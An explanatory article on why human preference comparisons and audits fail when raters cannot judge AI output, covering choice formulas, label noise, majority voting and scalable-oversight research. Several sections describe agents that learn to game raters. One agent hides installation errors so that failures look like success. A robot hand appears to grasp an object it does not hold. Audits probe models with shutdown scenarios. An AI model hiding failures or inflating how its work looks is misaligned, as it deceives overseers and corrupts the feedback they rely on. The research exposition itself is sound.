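# When human raters cannot judge AI output: the limits of preference feedback and of auditing stronger systems

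## What is a human comparison used for, and what is an audit?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its output. Someone reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one, and developers use many such picks to make the model more likely to give answers that people favour. The method became famous with OpenAI's ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Much of its appeal is that people can usually recognise a good answer far more easily than they can write one.

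Comparisons lose their appeal when people can no longer tell which answer is better. Models now write programs, proofs and analyses that the people judging them could not have written and sometimes cannot check. If a rater guesses, the choice still goes into the training data, and nothing marks it as a guess. Another way to oversee an AI system is to audit it, which means looking for faults in its work or conduct with whatever tests and tools will help. But an auditor may also know less than the system does, and it is not obvious whether audits then fail at the same point as comparisons.

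### From comparisons to a trained model

A *rater* is a person who says which of two outputs is better, or whether one output is acceptable. A *comparison* is one rater's choice between two outputs for the same request.

Before raters can do anything useful, developers need a model that answers requests. The long first stage of training, on huge amounts of text, produces a model that only continues text. Lambert (2025) gives an example in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, last revised in November 2026. Prompted with the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, a raw version of Meta's Llama 3.1 names George W. Bush, then goes on to state governors, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Developers fix this by training the model further on requests paired with good answers.

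*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF proper into three steps. First, developers collect comparisons. The model writes two answers to a request, and a rater sees them side by side and picks one. On some forms, raters also mark how strong their preference is. An early Anthropic form had an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, although only the win or loss was used in training. Lambert notes that being chosen over the other answer does not make an answer correct, since both may be wrong.

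Next, developers fit a *reward model*, a second model that predicts raters' choices. It is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Developers adjust it until the answers raters chose tend to get higher numbers than those they passed over.

In the last step the original model practises. It answers fresh requests, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Raters take no part here, because the reward model stands in for them. It is an imperfect stand-in, and a model that strays far from its starting point may find answers that exploit the imperfections. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the quantity to maximise,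 which in words is:

average score − τ × (distance from the starting model)

The number τ sets the strength of the penalty. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two models differ in the probabilities they assign to possible answers.

Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization. It still depends on what the raters could see.

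### The choice formula

To get from wins and losses to scores, developers need an assumption about how raters choose. The usual one is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β × (value of A − value of B))

The value of an output is how well it answers the request. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability. It equals one half when z is zero and approaches 1 as z grows.

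The factor β (beta) measures how well the rater can tell better outputs from worse ones. If output A is better than output B by one unit of value, a rater with a β of 5 picks A about 99 times in 100. A rater with a β of 1 picks A about 73 times, and one with a β of 0.1 a little over 52 times. A rater with a β of 0 chooses at random, however large the difference in value.

Liu and colleagues omit β from the formula, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. This doesn't matter for fitting a reward model, because only the product of β and the difference in value can be inferred from choices. A discerning rater comparing answers of similar value can produce the same record as a less discerning rater comparing answers that differ more. Adding ten to the value of every answer would change no probability, so choices provide information only about differences in value. A reward model's score therefore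 ranks answers to a request, but a high score does not guarantee that an answer is right.

As long as β is not negative, the formula implies that the rater picks the better output at least half the time. It can therefore describe a rater who guesses, but not one who picks a polished wrong answer over a correct one more than half the time.

### What part comparisons play in 2026

Lambert writes that RLHF is "now just one piece of post-training", which is everything developers do to a model after its first long stage of training. When software can check an answer, developers often reward the model for passing the check. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes this training as centred on mathematics and coding, where a program can compare the answer with a known solution.

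AI models have also taken over part of the raters' work. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, developers write a set of principles and a model picks whichever of two answers fits them better. A newer variant uses rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as a weighted sum of the scores that a judge, often another AI model, gives the answer on each criterion, with more important criteria counting for more. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition. It is easy to check that there are exactly five, but checking that each one "contributes uniquely to the overall theme" takes judgement, so the training is then only as good as the judge.

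People still compare outputs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers, alongside safety evaluation and adversarial testing. According to Lambert, it is not publicly known how the latest models divide the work between human and AI raters. Automatic checks suit tasks that have a *gold label*, meaning the best available answer to whether an output is correct, from exhaustive tests, proof checking or untimed experts. Human comparisons are probably most useful where developers have no gold label, which is also where it is hardest to find out that the raters were wrong.

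### Two programs, two questions

Suppose a property company wants a program that counts the days between two dates, for use with very long leases. A model writes two, Program A and Program B. Both are short, tidy and helpfully commented, and they agree on every date anyone is likely to try. But Program B treats every fourth year as a leap year. In the real calendar, century years are leap years only if they divide by 400, so 2000 was a leap year but 2100 will not be. Program B is therefore right for any two dates from 1901 to 2099, but off by one day for a lease that runs from 2026 to 2151.

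The rater is asked which program better answers the request. The rater has a few minutes, reads both programs and perhaps tests them with a birthday and today's date. The results match, but the form requires an A or a B, so the rater chooses by the comments or the layout, or almost arbitrarily. In the formula, A has the higher value, but the rater's β for this kind of difference is close to zero. The reward model receives only the letter, without the rater's reason or doubt.

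An auditor instead has to determine whether anything is wrong with Program B and whether they can show it, which doesn't require a Program A. The auditor can run Program B on ten thousand random pairs of dates across five centuries and compare the results with a trusted calendar, or ask the model how its program handles century years. Either method might reveal, for example, that Program B counts two days from 28 February 2100 to 1 March 2100, when there is only one. Anyone with a calendar can confirm this error, even if they cannot read code.

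Such a case is a *witness*, a short piece of evidence that lets a weaker checker confirm a fault. The alignment researcher Jan Leike relied on the same asymmetry in his 2023 talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He pointed out that people are poor at finding every bug in a large body of code, but if someone names the line and the input that makes it fail, checking the claim is much easier than finding the bug.

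An *audit* is a search for faults in a system's work or conduct, and it may use tests, tools, questions and sampling. It produces findings, whereas a comparison produces a choice. Developers may use the findings in training, or to decide whether to release a model or run a program. An auditor has more freedom than a rater in how to look for faults, but how much that helps depends on the kind of fault.

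An audit can also examine behaviour. Leike's essay *Alignment is not solved* (2026) describes how Anthropic does this automatically. An auditing model puts the model being audited in a scenario, such as one where it will soon be shut down unless it harms people, and tries to get it to misbehave. A separate model then judges the transcript. Leike calls the procedure "very imperfect" but also the best available measure of alignment, the degree to which a system acts as its developers intend. Anthropic reports the results of such an audit for Claude Opus 5.

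A *stronger system* is one more capable than its rater or auditor at the task in question. Whether a model qualifies therefore depends on both the task and the person judging it. The model that wrote the two programs may be more capable at that task than a rater who has never programmed, but less capable than an engineer who works on calendar software.

### Three reasons why a person cannot judge

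The rater in the example failed because they did not know one fact about century years. Raters can fail for several reasons, which call for different remedies.

The relevant facts may be hidden from the rater. If the company's form had shown only a few sample results from each program, even a skilled rater could not have told the programs apart. Casper and colleagues describe how researchers trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object, using feedback from raters who saw flat images of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move between the object and the viewer, because from that angle it appeared to be grasping the object.

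A rater may not understand the work even when all of it is on the screen, for example because they cannot read code or have never heard of the century rule. To create this situation in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people multiple-choice questions from practice papers for specialised exams.

Raters may also have too little time. A competent programmer would probably catch the leap-year slip in ten lines of code, but could easily miss it in two thousand lines with twenty more programs waiting. Bowman and colleagues created this condition too, by giving participants five minutes to answer questions about a short story of about 5,000 words, which takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

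Raters can be shown facts that were hidden from them, and a bigger budget can give them more time. Neither helps when they do not understand the work, which is why Casper and colleagues class the first two problems as tractable within RLHF and the difficulty of evaluating hard tasks as fundamental. The problems can overlap, since code that is on the screen but that nobody has time to read is, in practice, hidden.

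### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and scalable oversight

It also matters whether the task has a correct judgement at all. A *crisp task* has clear criteria for success on which experts reliably agree. A *fuzzy task* lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. The terms come from a November 2024 post on Leike's blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), builds on them. It classes proving a theorem as crisp and working out what a research paper implies as fuzzy. The talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives two more examples of fuzzy tasks: judging which of two replies is less offensive, and judging whether a person came to harm somewhere in a long series of actions by an AI agent.

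Whether a task is crisp or fuzzy does not determine how hard it is to judge. Counting days is a very crisp task, yet the rater could not tell the programs apart. Bowkis and colleagues point out that people readily see whether a picture contains a bus, although nobody can say exactly what makes the answer correct. They worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a large set of experiments shows about the safety of a new model. An auditor can settle a dispute about Program B by checking a calendar, but an auditor who finds a real weakness in that safety judgement may still fail to persuade a reasonable colleague that it is one. In January 2026 *Alignment is not solved* reported little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, after much of a year's work on them at Anthropic.

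Research on these problems is called *scalable oversight*. Bowman and colleagues define it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task requires. Leike illustrates the need for it with a graph. As AI improves, the difficulty of the tasks it can take on rises, while the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate stays the same. Leike expects RLHF to start failing about where the two lines cross. Most proposals aim to use AI to help people evaluate AI, so that people can reliably judge harder tasks.

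Such a proposal is hard to test because someone has to know whether the supervisors were right. Bowman and colleagues use a design called *sandwiching*, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Experimenters choose a task at which a model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts must get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts mark the result only at the end. This puts the non-experts in the position everyone would be in with a stronger system, but the design works only for tasks that experts can still mark.

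## How much does a comparison tell when the rater is guessing or misled?

The rater who could not tell the two date programs apart still had to enter an A or a B. How much developers can learn from such entries depends on how the rater goes wrong. *Random errors* fall in both directions and cancel when developers average many judgements, although the number of judgements needed rises steeply as raters approach pure guessing. *Systematic errors* mostly fall in one direction, so collecting more judgements does not remove them.

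### The information in one choice

Information theory puts a number on a single choice. Suppose that one of two outputs is better, that either could be with equal probability, and that the rater picks the better one with probability p. The choice then carries this many bits:

1 + p × log₂(p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A rater who is right 90% of the time gives about 0.53 bits per comparison, one who is right 55% of the time gives about 0.007, and one who is right half the time gives none. When accuracy is close to 50%, the information is roughly proportional to the square of the difference between the rater's accuracy and 50%, so a rater who is right 52.5% of the time gives about a quarter as much as one who is right 55% of the time.

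The formula also gives 0.53 bits for a rater who is right only 10% of the time, because anyone who knew this could reverse every choice. But a reward model learns from the unreversed choices. Developers would need gold labels for at least a sample of the comparisons to discover that the choices should be reversed.

### How many judgements a small difference takes

The same square determines how much data developers have to collect. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, considers people who compare the outputs of two models. If they prefer the second model's output with probability ½ + δ, the number of judgements needed to detect the preference is roughly:

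n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

The constant reflects the conventional choice of a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none and a 90% chance of finding a real one. If one model wins 56% of the time, δ is 0.06 and the comparison takes about 730 judgements. If it wins 51% of the time, δ is 0.01 and the comparison takes about 26,300. These are best cases because the rule assumes independent judgements and ignores ties.

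Lee then checked how often real comparisons are this close. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a request to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, 34 pairs of models had at least 200 decisive votes. Most were easy to separate, and 26 votes would have been enough at the median margin. But six pairs had win rates within ten percentage points of even, and the typical pair among those six needed about 500 votes. Comparisons were that close in 14% of cases for images and in 41% for code, which was tested on a platform where voters could see the programs run.

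Lee proves that when a difference is spread thinly over many kinds of request, no way of distributing the judgements does substantially better than following the mix of requests. A narrower set of questions can help. Preferences varied less from question to question on MT-Bench, a benchmark with fixed questions, than on Chatbot Arena, which made most differences easier to detect. Even on MT-Bench, three of 15 pairs were near ties, and the typical one needed almost 1,900 judgements.

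### What a win rate of one half can mean

Lee warns that an inconclusive result does not prove two models are equally good, since there may have been too few judgements. But even a win rate measured precisely at 50% is ambiguous.

Raters can split evenly over a pair of outputs for different reasons. The outputs may be equally good, as with two correct programs that differ only in their variable names. The choice may be a matter of taste, as with a rhymed and an unrhymed poem when half the raters like rhyme. Or one output may be clearly better, as with Programs A and B from the leap-year example, but no rater thinks to test the year 2100.

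Asking the same raters again would probably reveal the difference in taste, because someone who likes rhyme will tend to pick the rhymed poem twice. It would not distinguish the two correct programs from the pair with a hidden fault, since in both cases the raters have no basis for choosing. To tell these cases apart, developers need evidence other than votes, such as a test or an expert with more time.

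A rater's fluent explanation of a choice is weak evidence that the rater had a reason when choosing. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty online participants chose between pairs of AI responses and then justified their choices. Four times each, the justification page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had picked. Participants caught only 9% of the 200 swaps. In the rest, they defended a choice they had not made, and these justifications were as long as the genuine ones and took as long to write. One participant praised a swapped answer as "specific and accurate" although it called Lucifer a planet. Some participants may have noticed swaps without saying so, as 40% showed some form of awareness.

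### Majority voting

A common response to unreliable raters is to ask several and take the majority answer. The mathematics goes back to the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. If 101 raters judge independently and each is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 such raters, it is right more than 99.9% of the time. But if each rater is right 45% of the time, a majority of 101 is right only about 16% of the time, and adding more raters lowers that figure further.

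A good average can hide this problem. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time on nine out of ten comparisons, but only 40% of the time on the tenth, where the wrong answer is more polished. Their average accuracy is 76%. Taking a majority vote of 101 raters raises it to about 90%, because the vote is almost always right on the other nine comparisons. On the tenth, the vote is right only about 2% of the time, down from 40% for a single rater.

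These figures assume that raters err independently. Raters who read the same instructions, or who all try the same quick test, tend to make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, a shared misconception misleads every rater on 45% of comparisons, and every rater is right on the rest. Each rater is then right 55% of the time, and so is the majority, however many raters there are.

Even a weak correlation between raters reduces how much their judgements tell us. In the standard formula that Lee uses, n judgements with correlation ρ (rho) are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 101 raters are equivalent to about nine independent raters, and no number of raters is equivalent to more than ten. Detecting a win rate of 55% takes 1,051 independent judgements. This is impossible with a correlation of 0.001, because even unlimited judgements are then equivalent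 to only 1,000 independent ones. Lee found almost no correlation among Chatbot Arena votes on the same request. But users there seldom enter the same request twice, so this check had little chance of finding a mistake that many people would make about the same pair of answers.

A more ambitious approach is to estimate each rater's leaning and subtract it. The social network X does this to decide which crowd-written fact-checks, called Community Notes, to display. Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?*, analyse the method with a simple model:

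rating = quality of the note + (leaning of the reviewer × leaning of the note)

In their example, Note A has quality 0.8 and leans left (−1), while Note B has quality 0.6 and leans right (+1). Three reviewers have leanings of −0.5, 0 and 2. The neutral reviewer rates A above B, in line with their quality. If the zero point is moved so that a leaning of 1 counts as neutral, the same ratings imply a quality of −0.2 for Note A and 1.6 for Note B.

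The ratings give no reason to prefer one zero point over the other. Gamba and colleagues prove that any method using only ratings must choose one, and that the method used on X recovers true quality only if the average reviewer is neutral (assuming that a note's quality is unrelated to its leaning). Their subject is politics, but the algebra does not depend on it. If raters of AI output differ in how much they like confident prose, but all like it somewhat, we cannot tell from their ratings how much liking would be neutral.

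### Raters reward what they believe happened

Raters can make systematic errors even when their judgement is sound and unbiased. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse raters who reason sensibly from incomplete evidence. An AI agent carries out a task, and the rater sees only part of what happens. The rater estimates the value of what happened by averaging over the possibilities, weighted by their probability, and then chooses by the usual formula, with this estimate in place of the true value. The developers train as if the rater had seen everything.

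Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons, the reward model learns the value the rater believes a behaviour has. Training therefore favours whatever behaviour looks best. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.

The paper's main example is an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace in the log. In a version with simpler numbers, a successful installation is worth 1, a visible failure −1, and a hidden failure −1.1 because it also misleads the rater. The rater sees only the log, and a clean log makes the rater 80% sure that the installation worked. The rater therefore values a clean log at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1.1) = 0.58.

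| What happened | What the rater sees | True value | Believed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful installation | Clean log | 1 | 0.58 |
| Visible failure | Error message | −1 | −1 |
| Hidden failure | Clean log | −1.1 | 0.58 |

The hidden failure is the worst of the three outcomes, but the rater prefers it to the visible failure and rates it equal to success. With a β of 1 in the choice formula, the rater picks the hidden failure over the visible one about 83% of the time, whereas a fully informed rater would do so slightly less than half the time. The rater picks success over the hidden failure only 50% of the time, whereas an informed rater would do so 89% of the time. A million more comparisons would give more precise estimates of the 83% and 50% rates but would not change the rates themselves.

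Now suppose that installations succeed half the time. An agent that leaves errors visible has an average true value of 0 and an average believed value of −0.21. An agent that suppresses errors has a slightly lower true value, −0.05, but its believed value is 0.58, so training pushes towards suppression. Once the agent suppresses every error, it earns 0.58 whether or not the software works, so the feedback no longer gives it a reason to install the software correctly.

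With these numbers, even a suspicious rater would prefer a clean log to a visible failure unless they were more than 95% sure that the clean log hid a failure. The threshold is also high in the original example, although the values are different and the innocent explanation for a silent log is that the agent never attempted the installation. If hiding a failure adds a loss of 1 to the loss of 5 from the failure itself, hiding it gets the agent a better rating until the rater is more than 83% sure that a silent log hides a failure.

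### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues name two ways an agent trained like this can differ from the best possible agent. They define these by how much the rater overestimates or underestimates the value of what the agent did, averaged over many runs.

An agent shows *deceptive inflation* if the rater overestimates its value more than the best agent's and believes it is the more valuable of the two. The agent that suppresses errors is an example. The definition concerns only the effect on the rater's estimates, so the agent need not intend anything.

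An agent shows *overjustification* if the rater underestimates its value less than the best agent's, but its true value is lower. It gives up something of real value to make a good impression. The paper compares this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. In the software example, a successful installation normally produces no message, but the agent can turn on a long, detailed log that the rater would rather not read. If the rater tends to assume that no message means the agent did nothing, the agent learns to produce the log every time.

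Making raters more suspicious is an imperfect remedy because it can lead to overjustification. In one variant, the agent should stop after a first installation because a second would probably fail. A very suspicious rater takes the lack of further output as a sign of a hidden failure. Training then leads the agent to attempt the second installation anyway and leave all errors visible, because that is the only way to look honest.

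The paper's main theorem concerns cases where training and the truth disagree about which behaviour is best. If the behaviour that training favours is not truly the best, and the truly best behaviour is not one that training favours, then the favoured behaviour must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason fits in one line:

believed value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

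The favoured behaviour has a higher believed value than the best one but a lower true value, so either overestimation has gone up, which is called deceptive inflation, or underestimation has gone down, which is called overjustification.

The theorem does not show that training on partial evidence always goes wrong. The behaviour that looks best may be the best, even if the rater overrates it. The theorem also sets no upper or lower limit on the damage, and it assumes an idealised rater who calculates expected values over everything that might have happened. Lang and colleagues admit that people do not do this, but expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad.

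The problem would vanish for a rater who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaved. This rater would know that a clean log means success if the agent never hides errors, but only even odds of success if it always hides them. Ordinary raters see the log but don't know whether the agent hides errors.

### When the beliefs are known but the values are not

Suppose developers find out exactly what the rater believes. They know that a clean log makes the rater 80% sure of success, and they want to work out how much the rater values each outcome. Choices reveal only differences, so they can set the value of a visible failure at −1. The comparisons then tell them that:

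0.8 × (value of success) + 0.2 × (value of hidden failure) = 0.58

This is one equation with two unknowns. The true values, 1 and −1.1, satisfy it, but so do 0.58 and 0.58, which would describe someone who does not mind whether the software works, and 0 and 2.9, which would describe someone who likes hidden failures best. All three people would make the same choices at the same rates, and an agent trained on the third pair of values would try to fail and cover it up.

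Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the *ambiguity*, and prove that it contains exactly those changes to the values that leave every believed value unchanged (apart from adding a constant to all of them, which does no harm). Whether any ambiguity exists depends on the task. Knowing the rater's beliefs is enough to recover the values in their example with the long log, but not in the one with suppressed errors.

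Developers can remove the ambiguity with a different kind of evidence, but not with more of the same kind. Suppose some logs also report a suspiciously short running time, which makes the rater only 30% sure of success. These logs have a believed value of −0.47, which gives developers a second equation. The two equations have only one solution, 1 and −1.1. But this works only if the developers are right about both the 80% and the 30%.

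### Don't neural networks tolerate bad labels?

A serious objection to these worries about raters is that neural networks often learn well from labels that are mostly wrong. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, and for every correctly labelled image they added 100 with randomly chosen labels. The best network still recognised over 90% of new digits. If a network can learn from such noisy labels, perhaps a reward model can learn well despite its raters' mistakes.

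The experiment worked because the correct digit was still the most common label. With ten digits to choose from, a random label is sometimes right by luck, so about 11% of the labels were correct, and the rest were spread over nine wrong digits. Rolnick and colleagues also tried noise that favoured one particular wrong digit. Accuracy stayed high as long as the correct label was slightly more common than the favoured wrong one, and dropped when the two were equally common. The networks also needed more data as the noise grew. With ten random labels for each correct one, they needed 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy, and with 50 random labels they needed 10,000.

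The network does something close to taking a majority vote among the labels of similar images. A comparison has only two possible labels, so raters have to pick the better output more than half the time among similar pairs. Training can therefore tolerate raters who guess, provided that they are right slightly more often than wrong and there is enough data. This tolerance doesn't help when raters are wrong more often than right about a certain type of output, as they are when they compare hidden failures with visible ones.

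Wu tested the objection on reward models by swapping the winner and loser in some of the human comparisons in HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset. Random swaps reduced accuracy only slightly. With 10% of the labels swapped, the models predicted 0.9 percentage points fewer choices correctly. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers shrank faster, halving at 16% of labels swapped in a small model and at 33% in a larger one.

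The effect depended heavily on which pairs were swapped. Swapping the 30% with the clearest preferences left the gap mostly intact, but swapping the 30% with the closest scores nearly eliminated it. Those close pairs all had the wrong label, so the error there was systematic even though most labels in the data were correct. Real errors probably cluster in a similar way. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy and notes that raters disagree more on complex or ambiguous requests.

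Even pure guessing may bias the scores. When Wu swapped half of the labels at random, which removes all information about quality, the correlation between the scores and answer length rose from 0.16 to 0.39.

Other evidence suggests that reward models can tolerate some random labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on graded preferences, where raters also mark how much better an answer is. With a quarter of the labels replaced by random ones, the model scored 0.804 on a standard test where chance is about 0.5, close to its result without noise. With half replaced, it scored 0.757. Systematic shifts in how raters used the scale made almost no difference, but these shifts do not test what happens when raters put the answers in the wrong order. A rater who calls everything "much better" instead of "slightly better" still gets the order right.

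A reward model can also learn small errors if raters make them consistently. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers errors caused by raters' condition while they work, which raters with the same working conditions may share. Suppose two answers are equally good, but such an influence raises the probability of choosing one from 0.50 to 0.53. A reward model that fits the choices perfectly scores that answer 0.12 higher than the other. By Lee's rule, about 2,900 comparisons are enough to detect a preference of this size. The calculation is the same whether the preference reflects quality or bias, so a large dataset that helps a model learn subtle differences in quality also helps it learn subtle biases.

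### Correcting for what raters know

If developers know how raters go wrong, they can try to correct for it in training. The simplest correction assumes that raters pick the wrong answer with some fixed probability ε (epsilon). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version for direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model. The loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce, and the corrected loss is:

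((1 − ε) × loss with the label as given − ε × loss with the label reversed) / (1 − 2ε)

On average this removes the effect of the wrong labels. At ε = 0.5 the labels carry no information about the true preference, and the formula is undefined because its denominator is zero. According to the guide, most real error rates are between 0.05 and 0.2.

Correcting for random error can make a systematic error worse when the error rate varies and developers know only the average. Suppose raters are wrong on 10% of easy comparisons and 60% of hard ones, and a fifth of the comparisons are hard. The average error rate is then 20%. Applying the formula with ε = 0.2 to the hard comparisons raises the weight on the wrong answer from 60% to about 67%.

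A better correction would account for which raters can judge which questions. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, adjusts the Bradley–Terry formula for how well a rater's choices can be expected to match what the rater values. In a setting where raters were likely to be unreliable, this produced preference models that gave more weight to factual accuracy than existing methods did. One can picture this as a separate β for each type of question, low where the rater lacks the knowledge to answer it. Developers can then discount choices that are probably guesses. But the formula still can't represent a rater who consistently mistakes a polished wrong answer for the better one.

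When raters are misled, developers have to model the raters' false beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations of the installation tasks, using an artificial rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary training missed the best behaviour in all four, while training that took the beliefs into account found it in three. In the fourth, ambiguity remained and the agent kept hiding errors. The theory had also predicted ambiguity in one of the three successful simulations, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck. They also prove that if there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs lead to only small mistakes about values.

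Nobody could write down what a real rater believes about every possible course of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe beliefs using a few features that the rater cares about. This approach also covers raters who see everything but do not understand it. In one example, the features of a piece of code are whether it has a security vulnerability or a syntax error, how simple it is and whether it is valid. The rater evaluates four pieces of code and believes that none has a vulnerability, but one does.

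Even if developers know exactly what the rater believes about the code, they cannot tell how the rater feels about vulnerabilities, because the rater never thought there was one. The feedback would be the same whether the rater hated vulnerabilities or liked them. Adding a piece of code with a vulnerability that the rater does notice resolves the ambiguity, even if the rater still misses the other one, because the developers know about that mistake and can correct for it. In general, the ambiguity disappears if the features the rater believes they saw, across all the examples, can be combined to reproduce the features of any output the system might produce.

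That is a much weaker requirement than having a rater who is always right, and it is the most attractive part of the proposal. But developers need to know what the rater believed about each example, and Lang and Forré call exact models of belief unrealistic. They suggest using a large AI model's internal representations to build a looser model, which only has to be able to represent whatever the rater might believe and value. They prove conditions under which this would work, but they have not tested it.

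The calculation also assumes that developers know which features each output really has, which is often what the rater was unable to judge. Learning that people dislike vulnerabilities, for example, is useful only if something can recognise vulnerabilities in new code. The method can therefore help when the training system has access to facts that the rater cannot see, such as the commands an agent ran, but it helps much less when nobody can establish the facts.

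*Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck* (Rodriguez Dominguez, 2026) proves that if two different truths lead people to give the same feedback, no method that learns from that feedback alone can tell them apart, however much feedback it has. For example, if 30% of the logs that look clean hide a failure, any method that has only the raters' reactions to those logs will be wrong about at least 30% of them. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by treating the rater as a communication channel with limited capacity.

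The limit applies only when people are the sole source of information. Rodriguez Dominguez shows that an independent signal, such as the result of running a program, can lower the minimum error or remove it. His experiments on human preference data add little support, because the reward models did worse than chance with and without the extra signal. The mathematical result does not depend on those experiments. In the installation example, a short script that tries to open the software after each run would distinguish success from hidden failure, without any model of what the rater believes.

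## Where do human raters lose the ability to tell which output is better?

Only measurement can show how often real raters pick the better output and how quickly that rate falls as tasks get harder. Leike expects RLHF to start failing when AI can do tasks that are too hard for people to evaluate reliably. A stricter threshold is the task difficulty at which raters' choices match gold labels no more often than chance, which is 50% for a choice between two outputs and 25% for a question with four possible answers.

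Raters who score 50% on hard comparisons may be guessing, or they may be always right on half of them and always wrong on the other half. Accuracy can keep falling below 50% if harder tasks produce more convincing mistakes. Few experiments measure accuracy across the full range of task difficulty. Most measure it at only one or two levels, for one kind of rater and one kind of task.

### Why the point is hard to locate

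A calendar can settle a dispute about counting days, but the gold label for a legal memo or a treatment plan is usually the opinion of another person with more time or training, who may also be wrong. Suppose a rater is right with probability a, and the gold labels are wrong with probability g, independently of the rater. Then:

measured accuracy = a × (1 − g) + (1 − a) × g

If a tenth of the labels are wrong, a rater who is right 90% of the time scores only 82%, while a rater who guesses still scores 50%. Independent mistakes in the labels therefore make good raters look worse, but they don't change the point at which raters do no better than guessing.

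If the expert who sets the gold label and the rater both miss the same polished error, the rater's wrong choice is counted as correct. Human gold labels can therefore make raters look reliable on tasks where they are not. This is most likely on the hardest tasks, where experts struggle too.

Without gold labels, researchers often report rater agreement, which puts only loose limits on accuracy. When two raters disagree about which of two outputs is better, exactly one of them is right. If they agree 71% of the time, their average accuracy could be anywhere from 14.5%, if every shared choice is wrong, to 85.5%, if every shared choice is right. Raters who err independently and do better than chance would each have to be right about 82% of the time to agree that often.

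Raters may not err independently, since they can share misconceptions and working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that if stress pushes many raters in the same direction, quality checks based on agreement will not remove the error. The paper has no measurements of such an effect.

### Non-experts on graduate-level science

Outside their own field, even highly educated people can score close to chance. For *GPQA* (Rein et al., 2023), specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 four-option multiple-choice questions. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in a different field got only 34% right, even though they could search the web freely and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Specialists in the right field got 65%, or 74% after the researchers discounted clear mistakes that the specialists recognised afterwards.

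Suppose the non-experts scored 34% by knowing the answer to 12% of the questions and guessing the rest. If they had to choose between the correct answer and one wrong answer, they would be right 56% of the time. Each choice would provide about 0.01 bits of information and take someone with postgraduate training half an hour.

The researchers made the questions unusually hard for outsiders by paying writers a bonus when non-experts got them wrong, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary science questions. Answering a question also differs from rating an AI model's answer to it, because a written explanation might help a rater notice a bad step or might lead the rater to accept one.

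GPQA is now outdated as a test of models. GPT-4 scored 39% in 2023, not far above the non-experts, and a year later OpenAI's o1 outscored the specialists on the hardest part of the set. The human result is less outdated, because people have not become better at judging science outside their field as models have improved.

### Professionals comparing finished work

People judging work in their own occupation are much better placed to tell which output is better. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected tasks from 44 occupations, along with work by professionals averaging 14 years of experience. For 220 of these tasks, experts in the relevant occupation compared unlabelled work by AI models and by a professional. Comparisons took more than an hour on average, whereas the rater in the leap-year example had only a few minutes.

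Two experts who graded the same piece of work agreed only 71% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one called a tie and the other picked a winner. Part of the disagreement may be taste, since graders considered style and relevance as well as correctness. The graders were also not perfectly blind, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes called itself Grok.

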